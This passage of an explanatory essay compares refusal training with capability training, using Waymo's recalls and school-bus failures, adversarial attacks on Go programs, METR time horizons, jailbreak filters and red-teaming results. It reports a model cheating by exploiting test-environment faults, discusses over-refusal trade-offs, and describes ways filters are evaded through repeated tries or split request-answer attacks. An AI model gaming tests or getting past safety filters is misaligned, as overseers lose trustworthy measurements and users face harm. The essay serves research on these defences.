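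Resampling reduces the number of miles needed for such estimates. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary miles, and engineers alter the simulated traffic so that it occurs once in a hundred. If each simulated failure counts as only one ten-thousandth of a failure, the estimate still applies to ordinary traffic. Reaching an error of about 10% now takes 10,000 simulated miles instead of 100 million. The same technique can provide many more dangerous moments for training. However, it can multiply only events the simulator can produce, so it does little about surprises nobody has imagined.

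Restricting where cars drive helps even with unknown surprises. If 90% of the second car's surprises can occur only on freeways or in snow, keeping it away from both makes surprises ten times rarer at once. Achieving the same improvement by finding and fixing faults would take about 230 billion miles. Driverless taxis depend on such restrictions. They belong to a class called Level 4, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes as vehicles that need no human driver but operate only in particular areas or conditions. (The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

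Level 4 vehicles must be able to stop safely by themselves when something goes wrong. A car that recognised nine in ten surprises as unfamiliar, and stopped safely each time, would make dangerous surprises ten times rarer without any examples of them. It can also ask a person for advice. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero", but warns that companies need to take its effectiveness more seriously.

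Waymo has used several of these remedies in 2026. After one of its cars encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April, the company changed its operations the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026).

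Closed freeway lanes were still a problem for Waymo in November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, both for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) lists 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for the lane problem, so it kept the cars off freeways.

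### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are approximate and are derived from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
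|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries because it assumes that 32% go unreported. It does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

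Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone could not explain the difference from 58. The comparison also excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. The cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. Waymo's data now give a fairly strong answer for injuries on these streets.

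Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The distance is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that test applies only if there are no deaths and the car doesn't change, and Waymo pools the results of many software versions. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, which is too few for a useful comparison.

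A good average safety record can also hide rare failures. Crash figures reflect the hazards cars meet most often and omit dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's cars could recognise these buses and stop for them, but in autumn 2025 some of the cars drove on too early.

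Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. The first incident Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet received the new version.

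NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, near children who were getting off. The agency learned of the incident from a media report. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

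Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the cars prioritized waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. Police issued 12 citations between late September and mid-November, roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. There were no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in the crash figures.

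Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations that school year, including five after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. (Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.) The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours, and the company refused. In December the district lent its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for tests with two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News. Staging the rare case this way was much quicker than waiting for it to happen on the road.

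On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin failed for a different reason. It stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB reports that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The period after the update was longer and included many more miles, so this does not prove that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

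The original fault resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described in language models. The car had detected the bus, but a competing objective overrode its response. Waymo responded by changing which objective took priority, and more pictures of school buses would not have helped much. The January failure needed a different remedy because the car had stopped correctly, but the person it consulted made a mistake. Counting the rare cases in the training data would not have revealed either cause.

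### How far the comparison with refusal holds

Driving is a skill, so its many rare cases are evidence against the claim that training a skill avoids the extra work rare cases require. Cars that drove well enough under supervision still needed years of work before they could drive alone, mainly because driving alone required a much lower failure rate. This is what we would expect if safety and capability training differed only in the failure rate they require.

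Safety and capability are hard to separate in driving, because avoiding a crash depends on the same perception and prediction as ordinary driving. A supporter of the opposite view could reply that steering and following a lane are capabilities while waiting for a school bus is safe behaviour, so the history of driving shows safety lagging behind skill, just as it does in language models. This is partly convincing for the school buses, since the cars could see them and failed to follow a rule. It is less convincing for flooded roads and closed lanes, where a car has to work out what is in front of it and where it can go.

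Waymo's results by city suggest that much of this skill transfers. In the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, they had 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, compared with 82% fewer overall. But cities have much in common, and Waymo maps their streets in advance, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model's refusals transfer as well to a new language or a new kind of jailbreak.

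The clearest difference between self-driving cars and chatbots is that people looking for jailbreaks search for a model's weakest points, whereas few road hazards are aimed at a car's. Last year's miles are a reasonable guide to next year's on the same streets, but a fault rare enough to tolerate on the road may not stay rare in a chatbot. Evidence from cars therefore probably understates how much coverage of rare cases, or transfer to them, refusal needs.

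Many copies of the same software can fail together, a weakness that self-driving cars and chatbots share and human drivers mostly lack. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that turns off all the traffic lights. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars copes, 20 cars are still in trouble at the same moment. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will likewise tend to work on the others.

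A refusal resembles a safe stop, because both give up some usefulness to avoid a possible harm that the system cannot rule out. Suppose that answering a harmful request does damage H, and refusing a harmless one costs C. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, refusing is better when

p > C/(C + H)

If H is 1,000 times C, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%. Near that threshold, it would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. A strict standard can therefore justify a lot of over-refusal, unless the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

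The harm done by stopping also depends on the situation. A car that waits on an empty street inconveniences almost nobody, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that self-driving cars got in the way of an ambulance after a shooting in Austin, where such cars had blocked traffic before. The harm done by a refusal varies too. Refusing to discuss a dangerous dose of a drug may stop a poisoner, or it may fail someone trying to help a friend who has taken too much.

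Language-model developers have less room than self-driving car companies to restrict where their systems operate. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways until it fixes a problem and still run a taxi service. A company can limit a customer-service chatbot to questions about its products, but a general assistant is useful largely because people can ask it about anything, in any form.

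## How skills fare when held to the standard of safety

Self-driving cars had to fail very rarely, but few people were trying to make them crash. In the board game Go, by contrast, losing does little harm, but the opponent is always looking for a weakness. Go programs are a useful test of skill because the best of them play far better than any human and have no safety training that could fail.

### Superhuman Go programs under attack

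Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned KataGo's weaknesses rather than how to play well. This took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

KataGo plays better when it searches more steps before each move. The attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Its method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

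An earlier attacker had used a different trick, which worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues produced the stronger attacker by blocking that trick with a fixed rule and training again.

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against the defended programs.

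| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | Under 14% |
| Training on known attacks, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on known attacks, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
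| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% | – |

Training on known attacks stopped those attacks. The original attacker never beat the program that had trained on its positions, but after some retraining, the attacker won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. In the nine-round defence, each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, but was still vulnerable to the next one.

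Most of the successful attacks belonged to the same family. Human players find the differences between them subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well, but training the programs against one variant did not enable them to defend against the next. Transfer was weak even though this is a pure skill, where being helpful doesn't compete with playing well. A shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the weak transfer either. Only a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's own training games started from attack positions, but 18% of the games in the nine-round defence were against an attacker.

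Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully, since defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The defences also made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 steps of search, but a later version of the attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps.

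These attackers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, which gave them more freedom than someone attacking a chatbot has. The Go results therefore show what flaws can be found in a skill by a search that is longer and better equipped than a typical search for jailbreaks.

### Reworded mathematics

Language models have shown a similar weakness in school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark about the size of some of the fruit in a counting problem. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues ran an automated search with a cheaper model to find irrelevant sentences that misled models on many different problems. The same sentences raised a stronger model's chance of a wrong answer by more than 300%.

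A sentence that makes a model get almost any math problem wrong is the mathematical counterpart of a universal jailbreak. The results show that a skill can have this weakness, but developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are a poor guide to how large the weakness is in late 2026.

### How much work a model can do reliably

Most skills are never tested by a deliberate search for failures, but models can still do far less when held to a stricter standard. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures this with *time horizons*. It gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed four times in five.

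The figures below come from METR's data file as of October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The file had no time horizons for models released after April.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
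| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could be anywhere from about 5 to 61 hours. METR (2026) reports that a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices like the one it corrected as the tasks became too easy for the models.

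An 80% success rate is still far below what people expect of refusals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it gives no 99% horizon: the measurement would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve that METR fits does allow a rough guess. It assumes that

odds of success = (H/t)^b

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, so for Gemini 3.1 Pro

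b = ln 4 / ln(6.4/1.5) ≈ 0.96

The curve reaches a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, at a task length of about three minutes. For the six models in the table, the 99% horizon calculated this way ranges from about 20 seconds to three and a half minutes. A model that completes half of six-hour tasks might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

The true figures could be quite different. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The extrapolation for Gemini passes through that range.

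Models become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length as they become more capable. METR's data suggest that the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, the curve for Gemini implies that failures on a task of a given length would fall tenfold in about 15 months. This gives some support to the idea that skills need less training on rare cases, because general progress could make them more reliable without a special effort for each kind of failure. However, the Go results suggest that failures are much more persistent when an opponent searches for them.

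### Uneven success across kinds of work

A model's average performance can also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

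The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so improved ability may not explain the whole increase.

OpenAI's researchers found the agents very useful despite these failure rates. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When a survey posed the choice hypothetically, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep the agents. The agents failed on 21% of OpenAI's easier kind of work, but a safeguard that failed that often on requests for help with a weapon would hardly slow an attacker down.

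Models tend to do best at work whose results a computer can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

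One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark each answer right or wrong, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its purpose and context, so refusal may have more in common with evaluation design than with programming. A difference between refusal and coding could come from how easily developers can check answers during training rather than from safety itself.

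### What makes an unreliable skill useful

Checking also helps after training, because users can discard bad answers. Suppose a model gives a correct answer with probability s on each independent try, and a test accepts every correct answer but also a share w of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − s)w / (s + (1 − s)w)

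If a model has a success rate of 46% and a test catches 99% of its wrong answers, only about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the test catches just 90%, about 10.5% are wrong. A good test can therefore make a mediocre skill fairly reliable without any new training examples.

A model's repeated tries at a task are not independent, which limits the benefit of retrying. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed group, its overall success rate is about 50% on one try and cannot rise above about 67% with more tries. But when a test shows that the model has failed, the user can pass the task to a person.

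Testing along the way matters even more in long tasks. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty will succeed only 36% of the time, as Metavert points out. An agent that tests its work after each step can correct a mistake before later steps depend on it.

Models can also learn to cheat on tests. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Metavert also cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

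Ordinary use exposes many of the failures that testing missed. A programmer whose software crashes knows something is wrong and wants it fixed, so the model's developer may receive a description of the rare case without having to look for it.

### What a refusal lacks

Refusals can also be backed up by a filter that screens an answer before the user sees it, as in Maskey and colleagues' tests with encrypted requests. But the filter has to assess whether the answer could do harm, which can't be checked the way a program can be checked by running it.

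Repeated tries can also defeat a filter. Suppose a model answers a harmful request on 5% of tries and a filter misses 24% of those answers, as FAR.AI's automated judge did. A harmful answer then gets through on 1.2% of tries, and a hundred independent tries have about a 70% chance of producing at least one. The company can block accounts that keep trying, a defence that skills do not need.

The most important thing refusals lack is feedback from use. Someone who seeks a harmful answer and gets it is pleased with it and has a reason to keep the method secret, so developers must find these failures themselves through red-teaming and monitoring, or pay people to report them. They also cannot take back a dangerous answer, whereas a programmer can often undo a faulty code change.

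Some skills lack the same protections. Examples are giving medical advice and taking actions that an agent cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Developers probably notice rare failures in medical advice less often than failures to refuse, because few people search for prompts that make a model give patients bad advice.

### The missing experiment

The evidence from skills strongly supports part of the view that safety and capability training differ only in the standard applied. Even after enormous amounts of capability training, Go programs still fail in ways that an opponent can find, and time horizons show how little work a model can do when it must succeed nearly every time. People tolerate this unreliability because they can check answers, try again and correct mistakes.

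It is much harder to defend the claim that safety differs from skills only in the standard applied to it. None of these studies compares a skill with refusal at equal distance from the training data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples damaged refusals far more than it damaged science skills, and a difference in standards cannot explain that result. The science skills may have held up better because they had received much more training.

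A fairer test would train refusal and a skill on equal data and then search equally hard for failures in both. Researchers do not appear to have done this. They could start with one base model and choose a harmless category of request that it recognises about as well as harmful ones, such as questions about gardening. Then they could train three copies:

- One copy learns to refuse harmful requests.
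- Another learns to refuse gardening questions.
- The last learns to answer gardening questions with every measurement in metric units, and to answer other questions normally.

All three copies would get the same number of examples in the same languages and formats, including the same number of similar requests that should get an ordinary answer. The researchers would then test each copy in languages and formats missing from the training data, count errors in both directions, and give the same automated attacker the same number of tries against each.

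If all three copies failed equally often, the stricter standard would best explain why refusal seems to need more examples. If both refusing copies did worse than the one that learned to use metric units, the likely cause would be a conflict between refusing and being helpful. If only the copy that refused harmful requests did worse, something about harm itself would be hard to generalize. If that copy did best, the result would support the view that pretraining lets a model learn safe behaviour from few examples.

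The comparison would be practical at moderate failure rates. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 test requests for each copy, at the usual levels of statistical significance and power, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. At those lower rates, the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the model's.

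## Whether newer training methods lower the cost

The number of examples a developer needs depends on transfer and on the required failure rate. A new training method can reduce this number by improving transfer. Other methods make each example cheaper without changing the number, and safeguards around a model let developers accept a higher failure rate for the model itself. Developers have tried all three approaches. In published tests, the methods that change the model usually still leave failure rates of 5% to more than 50% on unfamiliar requests. Filters have done much better, but mainly in the few domains their developers built them for.

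### Written rules and reasons

A developer can write rules for what a model should refuse and train the model to apply them. OpenAI described one such method, *deliberative alignment*, in 2024. The model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, and developers then train it to answer the same way without them. Next, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers according to how well they follow the rules. The developer still needs a varied set of requests but doesn't have to write an answer to each one.

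Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. In theory, a reason can cover cases that no rule mentions. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about ten named poisons has no guidance on an eleventh unless it has also learned why the ten are on the list.

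*Refuse without Refusal* gives some support to this idea. It reports less over-refusal when safety answers contained only an explanation, but its experiments used familiar kinds of request. To find out whether reasons also transfer better to rare requests, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same requests and decisions, give reasons to only one, and test both in languages and formats missing from the training.

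A long document that balances many considerations could also be harder to generalise from than a simple rule. The agents that Slutzky and colleagues trained had a similar difficulty generalising safe behaviour.

### Reasoning before answering

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model to reason about safety without giving it written rules. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and collected several answers to each, along with its reasoning. They trained the small model only lightly on these roughly 3,600 examples, so that it learned to reason but still varied its approach.

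Reinforcement learning then used 2,000 other requests: some harmful, some ordinary and some that only sounded harmful. For a harmful request, a classifier scored the answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. If the highest score was s, the reward was

1 if s < 0.1, and otherwise 1 − s

A different model scored the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests. The researchers supplied only 2,000 requests, but the small model answered each one eight times in each of three passes, so it trained on about 48,000 of its own answers. This took 5 to 10 hours on four graphics processors.

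For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained another copy to imitate more of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same requests, then ran two automated attacks against both copies. When the written reasoning ended normally, the copy trained with rewards resisted one attack 93% of the time and the other 94%, while the copy trained on more answers resisted them 83% and 73% of the time. One attack prevented the reward-trained copy's reasoning from ending normally in nearly a third of cases, and that copy's resistance then fell to 84%.

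A third copy learned from rewards but did not reason before answering. It balanced safety and over-refusal better than the copy that imitated reasoned answers, so practice with rewards may matter more than reasoning. Combining rewards with reasoning worked best. A model can imitate good explanations without learning to apply them elsewhere, which is a risk for any method that relies on showing it such explanations.

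Harmless requests were essential to the training, because in early runs with only harmful ones, the reward soon stopped rising, the model's reasoning got shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests too. Some of the training requests came from the researchers' own attacks on the model, so the tests measured transfer from some attacks to others, not from plain requests to attacks.

Reasoning also takes extra compute for every answer. On harmful requests, the model wrote an average of 290 tokens of reasoning about hate speech and 457 about advice it might not be qualified to give.

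### Practice on misleading questions

If models fail on disguised requests because they rely too much on a question's surface wording, training on any misleading question might help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Routine Compliance* with 72,000 "cunning" questions based on posts from a Chinese internet forum. One is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that responds only to the short distance recommends walking, even though the car has to be there.

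Three small reasoning models learned through a form of self-teaching. A frozen copy of the model received each question with a note explaining the trap. The model being trained received only the question and learned to match the copy's predictions while writing its own answer. This training did not reward refusal. Some models also received ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones that sounded sensitive, none of which were jailbreaks.

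The table gives averages for the three models. The first three columns of figures show how often answers to harmful requests were unsafe or questionable in three public tests.

| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 81% | 61% | 4.3% |
| Cunning questions | 40% | 61% | 57% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 30% | 74% | 56% | 6.9% |
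| Cunning questions, then safety examples | 20% | 56% | 49% | 8.5% |

On WildJailbreak, the cunning questions reduced failures more than the safety examples did, and they also reduced over-refusal. This suggests that a model can learn to handle disguised harmful requests from training data other than examples of harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning on disguised requests. Among models with the same safety training, those that had first practised on cunning questions were hardly better at working out what the user wanted. But the share of cases in which a safety rule governed the response before any harmful planning was 14 to 16 percentage points higher. The practice therefore mainly helped the models act on a judgement of harm, and many of the failures in rare languages and jailbreaks also seem to occur at that step.

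They offered a theory of when such practice should transfer. A disguise changes the surface of a request but not its meaning, so ideally it would not change the model's internal representation at all. In simplified form, they proved for a linear approximation of a model that

average change in representation ≤ ρ × (a cos α + L sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface change that the training covered. The constant a is small if the model has learned the training questions well and they vary enough. L measures the model's sensitivity to surface changes it has never seen. If a is 0.1 and L is 1, a surface change that the training fully covered can change the representation by at most 0.1ρ, but one at an angle of 30 degrees can change it by up to 0.59ρ. Variety in training still matters on this theory, but some of it can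 come from puzzles, which are easier to collect than jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities in real models.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers did each training run only once and did not test the same self-teaching with ordinary questions, so the method itself may explain part of the result. They classed 681 of the 72,000 questions as safety-related and did not repeat the training without them. Those questions are under 1% of the total, but a few hundred safety examples had a large effect in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. Two of the models also lost about 5 and 7 percentage points on a programming test after training on the cunning questions alone.

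The benefit was smaller when the safety training was better. With a more elaborate method that trains models to check safety before answering, starting from the cunning questions lowered the average failure rate only from 17.4% to 15.1%. Failures rose in two of nine comparisons. Over-refusal fell from 4.2% to 3.1%.

### Filters trained on generated examples

Instead of improving transfer, a developer can have a model write the rare cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained this way. Its "constitution" is a list of harmful and permissible kinds of content, not the document about Claude's conduct. A language model uses the list to generate many synthetic examples. The developers then vary these examples and combine them with harmless text. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

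The first version used one filter for requests and another for answers. It added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two classes of attack that could evade it, including some in which the answer looked harmless unless read together with the request. The attacks also made the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filter may receive worse answers. The size of this effect varied greatly between attacks. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%.

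The main remedy was a filter that reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues did not need special training examples of rare cases for it, because their ordinary request filter worked well when they gave it both texts.

Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

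| Filter | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be luck. If the two filters were equally vulnerable, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find an attack that worked on all eight questions is also suggestive. Four such attacks on the first version took an average of 27 hours each, while the only one against the combined filter took 100 hours.

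Reading both texts took about 50% more compute than the first version, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small filter checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small filter uses a third as much compute as the larger one, so the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger filter on everything. With newer models and other improvements, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

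The final system replaced the small filter with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses activity that the model has already computed. This reduced the system's compute to less than a fortieth of the combined filter's. If the 23% figure for the first version is a fair baseline, the final system would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that obtained answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, experts working outside the main programme had found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

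Synthetic examples can therefore make a strict standard practical in a narrow domain. Developers still have to think of rare cases, since Anthropic found that its first filters lacked information that more examples could not have supplied. The refusal rate is also low partly because few harmless requests in this domain resemble requests for help with a nuclear weapon.

### Fixes that spread from one failure

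Developers can also wait for a failure and generate many variations on it for training, an approach researchers proposed in 2024 called *rapid response*. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates a similar process for fine-tuning the model itself. Its agent starts with a single bad answer and guesses what kind of request caused it. It then changes the guess slightly, tests each new version with 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests that it writes, and uses the results to choose the next one.

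Ten rounds of this produced 50 to 60 kinds of request, comprising more than 1,000 harmful requests and as many harmless ones. The agent held out about a tenth of the kinds, those least like the rest, and fine-tuned the model on most of the others and ordinary data. It adjusted the mixture over 30 attempts, aiming to bring the failure rate below 5% while losing no more than 1% on capability tests.

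Zhang and colleagues tried this on *sycophancy*, the tendency to give in when a user insists on something false. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a failure rate of 5.3% on the withheld kinds, and wrongly refused to give in in 1.1% of harmless cases. Showing the model 20 selected examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, left the failure rate at 35%.

The improvement was smaller on a sycophancy test that other researchers wrote, where failures fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the contrast suggests that the withheld kinds were still fairly close to the training data, since the same agent invented both. Training on generated variations may prevent failures similar to a known one without preventing kinds that nobody has seen.

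Adapting training to the model's weaknesses seems to help, as it did for the filter that Qi and colleagues trained. Zhang and colleagues applied a simpler method to one family of jailbreaks. They generated ten times as many requests as they needed and kept the tenth that worked best against the model. The failure rate afterward was 12.7% on kinds of jailbreak withheld from training. The process also depends on the model being repaired. With a Llama model that easily lost its skills, the agent devoted 85% of the training to ordinary data, and sycophancy fell by only a few percentage points.

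### AI agents that look for the training method

People still chose the training method in these studies, but in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents chose it. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

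The agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. A method's score on each test was the share of the model's shortfall that it removed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually worked in simulated multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so variety mattered in the tests that guided the search, as it does in training data.

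The agents also did better than the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. The conditions favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

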